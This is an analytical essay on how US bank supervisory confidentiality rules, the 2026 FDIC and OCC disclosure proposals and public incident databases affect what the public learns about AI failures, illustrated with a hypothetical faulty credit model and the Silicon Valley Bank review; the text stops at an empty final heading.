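# Supervisory confidentiality and public knowledge of AI failures

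## Why regulators promise secrecy, and what the public loses by it

Supervisory confidentiality means that a regulator keeps secret what it learns while overseeing a firm. Regulators defend it mainly by arguing that firms speak more openly when they do not expect the public to hear what they say. But it can also mean that only the regulator and the firm involved know about a failure. The loss to the public can be large in the case of artificial intelligence (AI), because many companies use similar systems, which can fail in the same way.

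In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI model to decide credit card applications. After a software update, the model treats a blank employment field as proof of unemployment, and over eight months it rejects 3,000 people who met the bank's standards. An examiner from the bank's regulator notices the rejection rate during a routine visit, traces the fault and tells the bank to correct it. The bank does so within weeks. US law bars the bank from publishing the examiner's findings, and the regulator does not publish them either. A second bank, which bought the same model from the same vendor, keeps rejecting people for the same reason. The 3,000 applicants have letters citing insufficient employment history, and they have no reason to doubt that explanation.

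### Terms

Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm by officials who inspect it and press for corrections. It is separate from writing rules and punishing breaches, though the same agency often does all three. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or contributed to it, as the credit model did. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The faulty update would have been a near miss if the bank's testers had caught it the night before its release. Definitions vary, which matters when comparing counts. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat near misses as incidents, and so does the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures.

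Near misses deserve attention because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events.

The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but withholds the name from others. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it, so cannot ask the sender questions. A regulator can publish a de-identified report, which is a single report with the details that point to the reporter or the firm removed. In the credit case, it might read, "A lender's model treated missing employment data as unemployment after an update." An aggregated report combines many reports into counts or summaries, for instance that examiners found data-handling faults in 14 of 60 credit models. Readers may still be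 able to work out whom either kind of report describes, which is called re-identification. For example, if only one large lender updated its card model that spring, readers could identify it even with its name left out.

### Who needs the lesson

The regulator needs nearly everything about the failure, including the bank's name, the code, the refusal figures and access to the staff who can explain them. Other banks need to know only how the model failed, because they can test how their own models handle blank fields without knowing which bank's model failed first.

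Different members of the public need different information. The refused applicants need the bank's name, because without it they cannot ask for a fresh decision or claim compensation. Researchers and voters could make good use of anonymous figures, such as how often examiners find faults in credit models and how long banks take to fix them, which would also help them judge the regulator. A rule that keeps the whole finding secret deprives all of these people of information, although the bank mainly worries about being named.

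### The candor argument as a decision rule

The candor argument holds that firms tell a regulator more when they expect that it will not become public. In its simplest form it compares two expected costs. A firm reports a failure if

k + rF + dH < q(S + H)

The left side is the cost of reporting, where k is the cost of preparing the report, r is the chance that it brings a penalty of size F, d is the chance that the public learns the firm's name, and H is the harm this does to the firm. The right side is the cost of silence, where q is the chance that somebody discovers it and S is the penalty for having kept quiet. Discovery also makes the failure public, so the firm suffers H as well.

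To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, let k = 0.1, r = 0.1, F = 5, H = 20, q = 0.2 and S = 10, with sums of money in millions of dollars. Silence then costs 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 6, and the firm's choice depends on d.

| Chance that the public learns the name (d) | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.6 | 6 | Report |
| 0.25 | 0.1 + 0.5 + 5 = 5.6 | 6 | Report, narrowly |
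| 1 | 0.1 + 0.5 + 20 = 20.6 | 6 | Stay silent |

The firm switches from reporting to staying silent at d = 0.27. A regulator that wants to name every firm and still receive reports must raise the cost of silence above 20.6. If the chance of discovery stays at 0.2, the penalty for silence must exceed 83, more than eight times its starting value. If the penalty stays at 10, the chance of discovery must exceed about 0.69.

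Solving the inequality for S gives the smallest penalty that will bring the report in:

S > [k + rF + (d − q)H] / q

The harm from publicity, by far the largest number in the example, affects the firm's choice through d − q, the chance of exposure after reporting minus the chance after silence. At d = 0.05 the firm would report even without a penalty for silence, because reporting makes exposure less likely. This weakens the case for absolute secrecy. A regulator can release some information, and accept some risk of re-identification, as long as d stays close to or below q.

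Near misses are harder to collect. They leave no victim to complain, so suppose that q falls to 0.02. Silence now costs the firm 0.6. Reporting under perfect secrecy also costs 0.6, because the paperwork and the expected penalty remain, so the firm has no reason to come forward. Without the penalty, reporting would cost 0.1. A safe harbor helps here. It is a legal promise that the authorities will not use a qualifying report to penalize the reporter, or will reduce the penalty. Wei and Heim find agreement in the safety literature that self-reported near misses should go unpunished.

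The rule leaves out several considerations. Some managers report because the law requires it or because they believe they should, regardless of the calculation. A reputation for honesty helps a bank with an examiner who will be back next year. The rule also omits the value of learning from other firms' reports. A bank gains when its rivals report but gains nothing directly from its own report, so each bank would prefer that the others reported first.

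*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a collective action problem among AI developers. Sharing an incident does some damage to a developer's reputation, and the damage looks worse if the developer cannot trust competitors to share theirs. H therefore depends on how much other lenders disclose. If every lender published its model failures, one more would attract little attention, and with H at 5 instead of 20, the penalty needed to support full naming would drop from 83 to 23. But it is difficult to get every lender to publish. The paper suggests that until regulators require sharing, developers could disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party.

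A firm can also choose to know less about its own failures. Wei and Heim point to research suggesting that companies that fear litigation may deliberately keep thinner records of what went wrong. Thinner records lower q and make the reports that firms do submit less informative, and a larger penalty for silence could make both problems worse.

There is little evidence on how large these effects are. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. This supports the candor argument, but it records what individuals said they would do, and a bank's legal department may reason differently. There is somewhat better evidence that the terms of a reporting duty change what companies do. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted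 data from their notification laws, and companies then did not report such breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap, according to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim describe.

### Prescott's argument for closed bank examinations

In *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, Prescott (2008), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, gave a more formal version of the candor argument for banks. Prescott argued that publishing supervisors' information makes it more expensive to collect. This was a response to the case for openness, which holds that supervisors already spend a great deal to learn the condition of banks, and that it would be wasteful for investors who want the same information to collect it again.

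Prescott and Slivinski (2009) explain the case for secrecy in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*. A supervisor cannot see everything inside a bank and depends on the information the bank provides. A bank with bad news already has to deal with the supervisor, and publication adds the market's reaction. Healthy banks have little to fear from either, but a weak bank may begin to withhold information just when the supervisor most needs it. The supervisor must then accept worse information or spend more to get it.

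The argument also holds that a supervisor that wants to keep its ratings secret must stop banks from publishing them too. Examiners give each bank an overall rating from one, the best, to five. If disclosure were optional, banks rated one would publish at once to distinguish themselves from the rest. Investors would conclude that any silent bank had a two or worse, which would give banks rated two a reason to publish, and then those rated three. Eventually only the weakest banks would be silent, and everyone would know what their silence meant, so allowing disclosure would have the same effect as requiring it.

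The argument assumes that banks hold information the supervisor cannot easily get elsewhere, and that they cannot publish a fake rating. It also depends on the purpose of the examination. In 2009 US supervisors ran a "stress test" on the 19 largest banks to see whether each could survive a continued severe downturn, and released the results. Prescott and Slivinski supported releasing them because the test was meant to restore investors' confidence, which it could not have done in secret. They also acknowledged an argument against secrecy, which is that publication may force a supervisor to act early on a failing bank. Their model deals mainly with the bank's incentives, not the supervisor's.

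*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings*, a 2024 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, disputes the conclusion. It points out that Prescott assumes banks have reasons to mislead supervisors even under secrecy, so penalties are necessary either way, and that his analysis omits any benefit publication might bring through market discipline and financial stability. Where such benefits exist, the post argues for publishing and raising the penalties for untruthful or incomplete answers, which means a larger S in the decision rule. This remedy is coherent, but the invented numbers illustrate how large the increase might have to be, and a penalty deters omissions only to the extent that somebody detects them. The post concedes that there is little research on the costs and benefits of publishing more.

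Prescott's argument for keeping bank ratings secret applies only partly to AI failures. Investors have no use for a rating unless they know which bank it describes. A lesson about blank employment fields keeps most of its value without a name attached, so the argument does not by itself justify keeping such lessons secret.

Voluntary disclosure could undermine de-identification, though. Suppose the regulator publishes a de-identified account of the faulty credit model, and reporters start calling banks. Every bank with a clean record has a reason to say so, and the one that declines to comment in effect identifies itself. De-identification may therefore need some limit on what the other firms can say about their own examinations.

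### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Secrecy is one of several design choices in incident reporting, and its effect depends on the others. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, rail and healthcare, and used their findings to develop a framework of seven dimensions for AI. The last column below applies the framework to the invented credit case.

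| Dimension | Options | The credit case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Accountability, through a correction at one bank |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Bank to examiner |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Rights: wrongful refusal of credit |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Harm event |
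| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Regulatory action only |

In this scheme, a "hazard" is a flaw in the system itself, and a "situation" arises when that flaw meets outside conditions in which it could do damage. An open report publicly names the reporter.

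The first dimension, the system's goal, constrains most of the others. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. A voluntary system will receive few reports if they go straight to an agency that can issue fines. They suggest that a government with both goals may need more than one system.

Much depends on which body receives and holds the reports. People more readily trust a body that cannot punish them, which is one reason NASA runs the confidential reporting system for US aviation. Such a body may also be more willing to receive reports, because a regulator sometimes has reason not to ask for them if the failures they describe would reflect badly on its own work.

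Full anonymity seems to be uncommon for companies, as opposed to individual employees. Most of the mandatory company systems that Wei and Heim reviewed were open or confidential, and they note that anonymous reports are harder to verify and follow up. Their framework does not establish which combination is best for AI. They did not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits, and the nine industries they studied are all in the United States.

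### What public databases collect

The public learns about some AI failures without a regulator's involvement. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, modeled on the shared accident records of commercial aviation. The database opened with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, and it groups reports of the same event under one incident number. By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1,618. Anyone can submit a report and editors review it, but they do not independently settle every factual claim. The database depends heavily on its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, who has contributed 902 new incidents, while all anonymous submitters together have contributed 156.

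The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. It draws on news articles and listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards by mid-November 2026. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined these two collections with a third and removed duplicates and reports in which no harm had occurred, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016.

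Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or diffuse harms. The faulty credit model causes harm of this kind. Each applicant sees a single refusal, and the pattern is visible only in the bank's own figures.

The totals are also a poor guide to trends. A rising count may mean that AI systems have become more harmful, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested in them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton 2026) reports that the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 included a cluster from Kosovo, largely because Atherton had decided to search back through the local coverage.

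For other firms, the worst gap is in technical detail. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and concluded that the database falls short of its original aim of helping engineers avoid one another's mistakes, because news stories seldom explain how a system failed. Aviation databases draw on the work of specialist investigators, but most AI incidents have no equivalent. The editors have tried to fill the gap by inviting the systems' developers and users to respond, but only 5.8% of new incidents have drawn a response since that effort began.

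Company filings to investors do not supply the missing information. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings that US securities law requires. The companies that supplied or used the systems had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next periodic filing. The law requires companies to disclose what would matter to an investor, and wrongly refusing 3,000 card applicants may not meet that test.

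Developers and the firms that use their systems hold fuller records of AI incidents than the public can see. They can collect comprehensive data on their own incidents, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, but outsiders cannot analyze what stays in an internal database. A supervisor with the power to inspect can read those records, so the rules on what it may disclose are unusually important for AI.

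## The secrecy of US bank examinations

Three federal agencies examine most US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, along with the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most of the remaining state-chartered banks and insures deposits at 4,345 institutions. Each agency has its own disclosure rule that keeps examiners' findings secret unless an exception applies. In 2026, the FDIC and the OCC proposed adding exceptions.

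### What an examination produces

The main product is the report of examination, which sets out what the examiners found and how they judge the bank's condition. Supervisory letters deal with particular problems, often between full examinations. They may contain "matters requiring attention," the regulators' term for faults that the bank must correct. The overall rating in Prescott's argument for secrecy comes from the CAMELS system, named for the initials of what examiners grade: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

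Confidential supervisory information (CSI) includes all of this material, the examiners' internal memos, and much of what a bank writes in reply. In the credit card case, the fault with blank employment fields would probably appear in a supervisory letter as a matter requiring attention.

A bank's directors, officers and employees may read the examination findings. Current rules on showing them to outsiders vary by regulator. A bank supervised by the OCC may show them to its lawyers, its auditors and some consultants without the agency's approval. A bank supervised by the FDIC needs approval to show them to almost any outsider except its parent company. Agencies share findings with one another, but customers, investors, journalists and rival banks ordinarily do not see them.

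### The law behind the secrecy

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) opens federal records to anyone who asks, subject to listed exemptions. Exemption 8 covers matters "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that an agency prepares or uses in supervising financial institutions. Courts have read it broadly. In the footnotes to its proposed rule, the OCC (2026) cites a 2014 decision that the words "related to" cast "a wide net of non-disclosure" over documents with a logical connection to such a report. The exemption allows an agency to refuse a request, but it does not stop the agency from publishing the record, and it does not bind the bank.

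The bank examination privilege protects the same material in lawsuits. If the refused applicants sue the bank and demand the examiner's letter, the bank must notify the OCC, which can object even though it is not a party to the suit. Only the regulator can waive the privilege, so the bank cannot hand over the letter even if doing so would help its defense. Judges can still order disclosure when a litigant's need is strong enough.

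The agencies' own rules forbid a bank to disclose its examination report without permission, and treat the report as government property even when it is in the bank's files. Congress has separately made it a crime for examiners to leak. For everyone else, regulators have pointed to 18 U.S.C. 641, a general theft statute that makes it a felony to steal or knowingly convert a record or "thing of value" of the United States. On this theory, a bank that published its own report without permission could be guilty of stealing it from the government.

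### How the property claim arose, and what the courts did to it

In *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*, Gannon, Steele and Tahyar traced the history of this theory. Gannon and Tahyar are bank lawyers, Steele is a former Treasury official, and they say they seldom agree on policy. They found the property claim in a 1943 federal rule and suspect it is older. Regulators did not share examination reports with the banks they examined until 1916, and then only in summary. This may be why regulators came to regard the reports as the government's papers.

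In July 1967 all three agencies issued final rules to implement FOIA, without first proposing them and without a preamble. Each rule declared that a bank's copy of its examination report belonged to the agency, but none cited a criminal statute. In January 1974 the OCC added, again without explanation, that unauthorized disclosure of a report might bring the penalties in section 641. The agencies later extended the property claim from the report to everything that Exemption 8 covers. Congress had written that exemption to let agencies withhold documents, but after the extension it also determined which disclosures might be a felony.

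The theory works only if supervisory findings are property, and in 2020 the Supreme Court made that harder to argue. In *Kelly v. United States*, the Court unanimously threw out the fraud convictions of New Jersey officials who had closed lanes to a busy bridge to punish a local mayor. The fraud statutes protect only property, and although the officials had abused the government's power to regulate traffic, they had not set out to take its property.

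*United States v. Blaszczak* applied this reasoning to confidential plans that had leaked from the federal Medicare agency to investors. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York had ruled that such information was government property. The Justice Department abandoned that position after *Kelly*, and in 2022 the court agreed with the Department's new view. The Department now holds that confidential government information must typically have "economic value in the hands of the relevant government entity" to count as property under the fraud statutes. It added that a related but not necessarily identical analysis applies to a "thing of value" under section 641.

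In *United States v. Aytes*, an FDIC employee had copied several banks' resolution plans, or "living wills," which describe how to wind up a large bank if it fails. In 2019 the trial court found that the employee had deprived the FDIC only of the thumb drives holding the copies. After *Kelly*, the prosecutors moved to dismiss the case.

Gannon and colleagues conclude that supervisory information is not property. The OCC is more cautious, writing only that the cases call into question when the Justice Department would prosecute. The OCC's reading fits the decisions better, because *Kelly* was about fraud statutes and the Department left open some difference between the two tests. But a prosecutor who charged a banker under section 641 would have to overcome the Department's own brief. Regulators keep their civil powers, so they could still penalize a bank that published an examiner's letter.

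### The regulators' defense

The OCC wants to loosen its rule, but it also restates the candor argument. It warns that if critical findings became public, customers, investors and business partners might leave the bank, and in the worst case depositors might rush to withdraw their money. The OCC adds that examiners would also become reluctant to write meaningful criticism if they thought it might start a run, a point missing from Prescott's argument, which focuses on the bank's incentives.

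Courts have generally described preventing bank runs as the main purpose of Exemption 8, and protecting the relationship between banks and supervisors as a secondary one.

For AI failures, the argument that disclosure would make banks less candid with examiners is probably stronger than the argument that it could cause runs. A run requires a named bank and some reason to think that deposits are in danger, and a de-identified account of a credit model that misread blank fields provides neither. The candor argument applies more widely, since a bank may want to hide anything embarrassing, whether or not it threatens the bank's survival. The OCC supports both arguments with case law and its own supervisory experience, but it does not estimate how much less banks would tell examiners if some findings became public.

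### What the critics say is lost

In *The curse of confidential supervisory information* (Brookings, 2019), Peter Conti-Brown, a scholar of banking law and history, named four groups that lose under the current confidentiality rules.

- **Consumers.** Examiners find practices such as racial profiling, fraudulent fees and the reordering of customers' transactions to increase the bank's revenue. They often choose not to disclose them.
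- **Investors.** Securities law rests on disclosure, yet a bank can keep bad supervisory news from its shareholders. A well-run bank cannot publish the good news either.
- **Banks.** They cannot publicly discuss what supervisors demand of them, which makes it harder to manage the risks that supervision itself creates. Conti-Brown thinks that banks can exaggerate this complaint, but that it is real.
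- **Scholars.** While writing a history of bank supervision with Sean Vanatta, he found that agency lawyers would not release some records more than a century old. Officials had deliberately destroyed others.

The refused card applicants belong to the first group.

Conti-Brown's most radical remedy is to abolish CSI. A milder one is to publish redacted examination reports and final CAMELS ratings in a form that hides their source. A still milder one is to preserve every record and publish it after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does with its monetary policy deliberations after five years. He would prefer a delay of years but would accept decades. At the least, he wants a panel of experts to review the system.

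Ratings without bank names cannot inform investors about the health of individual banks, although Conti-Brown hopes redacted ratings would. Delayed release can serve a historian, who can wait five years for a record, but another bank running the same faulty model needs the information within weeks.

Gannon and colleagues focus more on how secrecy serves the supervisors. They accept it for trade secrets and national security, but they argue that agencies regularly use the confidentiality of supervisory information to protect their own staff. Some critics accuse examiners of being too close to the banks and others of pursuing political goals, but outsiders cannot test either accusation. After the bank failures of 2023, including that of Silicon Valley Bank, Congress and the public wanted to know what examiners had seen and what they had done about it. Even the Treasury Secretary needs a waiver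 or a special arrangement to see this information.

Gannon and Tahyar represent banks, which stand to gain from looser rules. But greater openness would expose lenient supervision as readily as harsh supervision, so their argument is not just convenient for their clients. In the credit card case, nobody outside the agency could ask why examiners took eight months to notice the fault.

### The 2026 proposals: more sharing in private

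The FDIC (2026) published its proposal in June and the OCC followed in August. Most of the new exceptions would let a bank show CSI to people it does business with. The table lists who could receive it without the agency's prior approval.

| Recipient | FDIC | OCC |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates, such as a parent company | Yes | Yes |
| Outside lawyers, accountants and auditors | Yes | Yes, on the same terms as other service providers |
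| Other service providers, including technology vendors | Yes | Yes, if incorporated in the US and the bank keeps a log |
| Owner of more than half the voting shares | Yes | Under consideration |
| Future senior executives | After a job offer | One candidate at a time for each post, with the board's approval |
| Possible merger partners | Up to three in five years | Up to three per transaction |
| Nonprofits that pool several banks' data | Under consideration | Yes, for collections lasting up to three months |
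| Other banks, to spread good practice | No | Under consideration |

The FDIC would require a business purpose for these disclosures. The OCC's draft would require them to be necessary or appropriate for effective supervision. Under both proposals, recipients other than affiliates would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the agency could enforce in court.

Under most of the exceptions in the OCC's proposal, a vendor, merger partner or other recipient of CSI, such as an examiner's letter, would have to keep it from the public, just as the bank must now. ABA Banking Journal (2026), a publication of the American Bankers Association, described the proposal as allowing banks to "publicly share" CSI on certain conditions, which is misleading for these exceptions.

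The FDIC presents its exceptions largely as a way to reduce paperwork. It received about 2,900 disclosure requests over ten years, many of a kind it routinely approves, and decisions take up to two weeks on average. It estimates that the new rule would have made 655 of those requests unnecessary. The direct saving is only about 69 requests and $19,807 a year for the whole industry. The FDIC expects larger benefits from quicker business decisions and from information sharing that banks now avoid, but it has no data to measure them.

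The OCC received only 102 requests in 2025. It believes that the reference to criminal penalties has discouraged banks from asking. That may explain the low number, but it is also possible that few banks want to share more than they already can.

Private sharing could still help spread lessons about AI. Under either proposal, the bank in the credit card case could show the examiner's finding to the vendor that sold it the model. The vendor would then understand the fault, but its confidentiality agreement would prevent it from showing the finding to the second bank that bought the model.

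The FDIC's proposal offers a way around this if its examiners have inspected the vendor itself, as they do with 108 service providers. The vendor could share the findings with its current bank customers, but not with prospective ones. The FDIC could also send the findings to those current customers directly. This second route is probably more useful, because the vendor would have no duty to share the findings and a commercial reason not to.

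The OCC is considering an exception that fits the case even better. It would let one bank share CSI with another to inform best practice, perhaps with a copy to the OCC within 15 days. The exception appears in the proposal only as a question for comment. The OCC worries that banks might pressure one another to disclose CSI, which could make them less candid with examiners.

### What could reach the public

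The OCC's draft rule makes an exception for published statistics and for any "anonymized anecdote." A person who has received CSI could publish it in either form if the publication did not reveal anyone's affairs, alone or combined with other public information. A de-identified account of the faulty credit model would qualify only if readers could not identify the lender.

It matters who publishes the anecdote. If the bank posted it on its own website, readers would guess whose model had failed. The vendor's confidentiality agreement would let the vendor use the finding only for its work with the bank. A trade association with many members would be better placed to publish it, and the regulator better still. The OCC would not need the exception, since its draft rule lets it disclose non-public information whenever it thinks disclosure may be necessary or appropriate. The FDIC could do so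 on its own initiative for "good cause." Unless another law forbids it, the decision to publish a de-identified account of an AI failure would therefore rest largely with the regulators.

A bank could also publish more of its own records. The OCC would exclude from CSI any information in the bank's possession that the bank created or collected for its own business purposes. The exclusion would not cover information that the bank prepared in response to supervision or enforcement, or that contains or summarizes supervisors' feedback. In the OCC's example, the copy of a business plan on the bank's computers is not CSI, but the copy that the bank gives to an examiner is. The FDIC proposes a similar exclusion.

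For AI failures, this exclusion would make the order of events important. If the bank's engineers had found the blank-field fault during routine testing, the bank could publish their report. If the examiner found it first and the bank then wrote an analysis for the OCC, that analysis would be CSI. The bank could still publish its raw rejection figures, which it collects for its own purposes, but it could not add that an examiner had criticized them. A bank that looks for its own faults would have more freedom to explain them, though neither proposal would require it to do so.

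CSI could also reach the public as pooled data. The OCC would let banks give CSI to a nonprofit organization that anonymizes it, combines it with data from other banks and publishes the result. The OCC gives the example of a university or think tank studying emerging risks from novel technologies, which could well include AI. Each bank would need a written agreement with the nonprofit that describes a specific collection lasting no more than three months, which would suit a one-time survey of faults in credit models better than continuous monitoring. Banks would also choose whether to take part, and if those with poor findings stayed out, the published figures would make the industry's models look better than they are. A trade association could use the pooled data for lobbying and never publish it.

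The FDIC has drafted no rule on pooling. It asks for advice instead:

- Question 20 asks which organizations should receive the data, for what purposes, and how to avoid antitrust problems.
- Question 21 asks whether to limit the kinds of information that banks may share, and whether the limits should depend on the recipient.
- Question 22 asks whether the FDIC should act to prevent outsiders from reverse engineering a bank's identity, and if so how.
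- Question 23 asks how much the organizations should be able to say publicly, and what to do about the risk of inaccurate statements.

If a trade association published a misleading, de-identified summary of examiners' findings, outsiders could not check it against the originals. The FDIC could correct it, but might have to reveal more confidential information to do so.

Both agencies would also relax secrecy after 25 years. The FDIC would let a bank release material that had not been created or modified in that time, unless the agency notified it otherwise and subject to privacy and trade secret laws. The OCC would release records at least 25 years old in response to FOIA requests, unless an exemption applied and there was good cause to withhold them. A historian could therefore request OCC records directly from the agency, rather than depend on a bank's willingness to release them as under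 the FDIC's rule.

The OCC reasons that after 25 years most of the people involved will have left and the criticisms will no longer describe the bank. This is convincing, but it would probably be just as true after a shorter period, and both agencies ask whether 25 years is the right length. A 2026 finding about a credit model would become available in 2051, when it would be of little use to anyone who builds or tests models.

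The OCC also asks whether it should itself publish some older CSI, such as matters requiring attention or ratings, and whether to aggregate or anonymize it first. It does not suggest how old the information should be. The public could learn more about AI failures from publication after a year or two than from the 25-year rule, because publication would not depend on a bank's cooperation or on somebody knowing which record to request.

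The OCC would remove the reference to section 641 from its rule, bulletins and examination reports because it believes the threat discourages lawful disclosure. It could still refer a leak to the Justice Department, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. It would make a smaller change to its property claim. Under the draft, the OCC would own non-public information while it holds it, and also when others hold it, to the extent that the rule restricts further disclosure. The second part is nearly circular, since the restriction itself would create the property right. The FDIC would keep its broader claim that confidential information in anyone's possession "remains the property of the FDIC."

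### Limits on copying examination data

While the two agencies were proposing to let banks share more, regulators were also trying to reduce the amount of sensitive material they hold themselves. In July 2026, the OCC and other banking agencies announced a "coordinated approach" to sensitive examination information, according to ABA Banking Journal. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* that the agencies will restrict how they send and store highly sensitive material, use alternatives such as reviewing it on the bank's premises, and notify banks within 72 hours if someone compromises their data.

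Better security could encourage candor without reducing what the public learns. In the decision rule for reporting, a leak from the regulator could reveal the firm's name to the public, so preventing leaks lowers *d*. Banks might then show examiners more. However, FOIA covers only records that an agency has. If examiners read a model's test results at the bank and take no copy, the agency will have nothing to release if someone requests them 25 years later. It will then depend more on the bank whether the results survive and whether anyone outside sees them.

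### Where the proposals stand

Comments on both proposals were due on October 5, 2026, after the FDIC extended its original August deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December. They may never do so, since the OCC proposed narrower changes to its FOIA rules in 2024, received five comments and did not finalize the changes.

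The Federal Reserve does not appear to have proposed a matching rule in 2026. In January, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, argued that broad CSI labels can impede the coordination and risk-sharing that make banks safer, according to Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2019) began the previous round of changes to its disclosure rule. The current rule already lets banks share CSI with their lawyers, auditors and service providers without a request.

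Differences between the agencies' rules could limit the effect of any reform. Both proposals leave other regulators' restrictions in force, so a bank would have to satisfy both the FDIC's and the Federal Reserve's rules before sharing a finding that belonged to both agencies. According to ABA Banking Journal, the American Bankers Association asked the regulators in October to coordinate better so that banks would not face conflicting requirements.

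## What happened when bank findings were published

If the candor argument is right, publishing findings should make banks more guarded. US regulators have lifted some of the secrecy in three ways. They released the file on Silicon Valley Bank after it failed, began publishing formal enforcement orders in 1989 because Congress required it, and since 2009 have run stress tests and published the results for each bank by name. Nobody designed these as experiments, and we can learn more from them about regulators and depositors than about what banks say to examiners.

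### The file on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology start-ups and their investors, had about $209 billion in assets when it failed on March 10, 2023. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, assigned the review of what had gone wrong to staff who had not supervised the bank. The Federal Reserve (2023) announced the results on April 28 and released 25 supporting documents, including material that its rules normally keep secret. The documents include supervisory letters, CAMELS examination reports and an unfinished enforcement agreement (Federal Reserve, *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials*). The Board decided that, because the events were exceptional, the public interest outweighed the need for confidentiality.

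SVB had 31 open safety-and-soundness findings when it failed, about three times the average for its peers. Examiners had classed 12 of them as matters requiring immediate attention, the more urgent grade. The table shows some of the findings the Federal Reserve listed.

| Sent to the bank | Open finding |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Weak independent checks on technology |
| November 2021 | Six faults in managing liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand), including a poorly designed internal stress test |
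| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk-management program and internal audit |
| October 2022 | Four faults in controlling access to computer systems |
| November 2022 | Faults in modeling interest-rate risk |
| January 2023 | Weak management of risks from outside suppliers |

Thirteen of the 31 findings concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only one dealt specifically with interest-rate risk, a main cause of the failure. Someone who saw the list in early 2023 would have learned that the bank was badly run but might not have guessed how it would fail.

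### How the bank changed its models

SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. One of its measures of this risk was the economic value of equity, which is the present value of its assets minus the present value of its liabilities. The bank estimated how far this would fall if rates rose. A simplified version of the calculation is:

change in equity ≈ −(D_A × A − D_L × L) × Δr

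Here A is the value of the assets, L is the value of the deposits, and Δr is the change in interest rates. D_A and D_L are durations, which measure how sensitive each value is to rates. Most of SVB's deposits had no maturity date, so the bank had to assume how long customers would leave their money there. Assuming a longer time raised D_L and reduced the estimated loss.

Suppose a bank has $200 billion in assets with a duration of 4, $180 billion in deposits with an assumed duration of 2, and $20 billion in equity. By this formula, a rise of one percentage point in rates would cost it $4.4 billion, or 22% of its equity. If the bank changes the assumed duration of its deposits to 3, the loss falls to $2.6 billion, or 13%. With a limit of 15%, the bank would be back within it without selling any bonds.

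SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022. It had breached its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. Another chapter, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG is SVB Financial Group, the bank's parent company), describes the new assumption as poorly supported. The bank based it on a consultant's study and its own analysis, but many of the deposits were recent, there was little historical data, and rising rates tend to make customers move their money sooner. The change helped only temporarily before the bank breached its limits again. During the same months, SVB was removing hedges that protected its income against rising rates.

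The bank revised its liquidity model too. At the end of August 2022, an internal test of whether it could meet 30 days of heavy withdrawals showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion. In October, management changed two sets of assumptions. One change reduced the amount the test required by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. The bank also took some real steps, such as borrowing more. The reviewers could not establish why management changed the assumptions, but they concluded that changing a model is not an appropriate way to get back within a limit.

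In November 2022, examiners told SVB that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable. The simulations had predicted that the bank's net interest income would rise, but it had fallen.

SVB discussed the new deposit assumption with its supervisors in January 2022, three months before adopting it. They documented no concerns about the bank's interest-rate modeling in early 2022. Supervisors also knew about the October changes and planned to evaluate them in a 2023 review. The candor argument concerns whether supervisors receive information, but here they received it and did too little with it.

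### What outsiders could see

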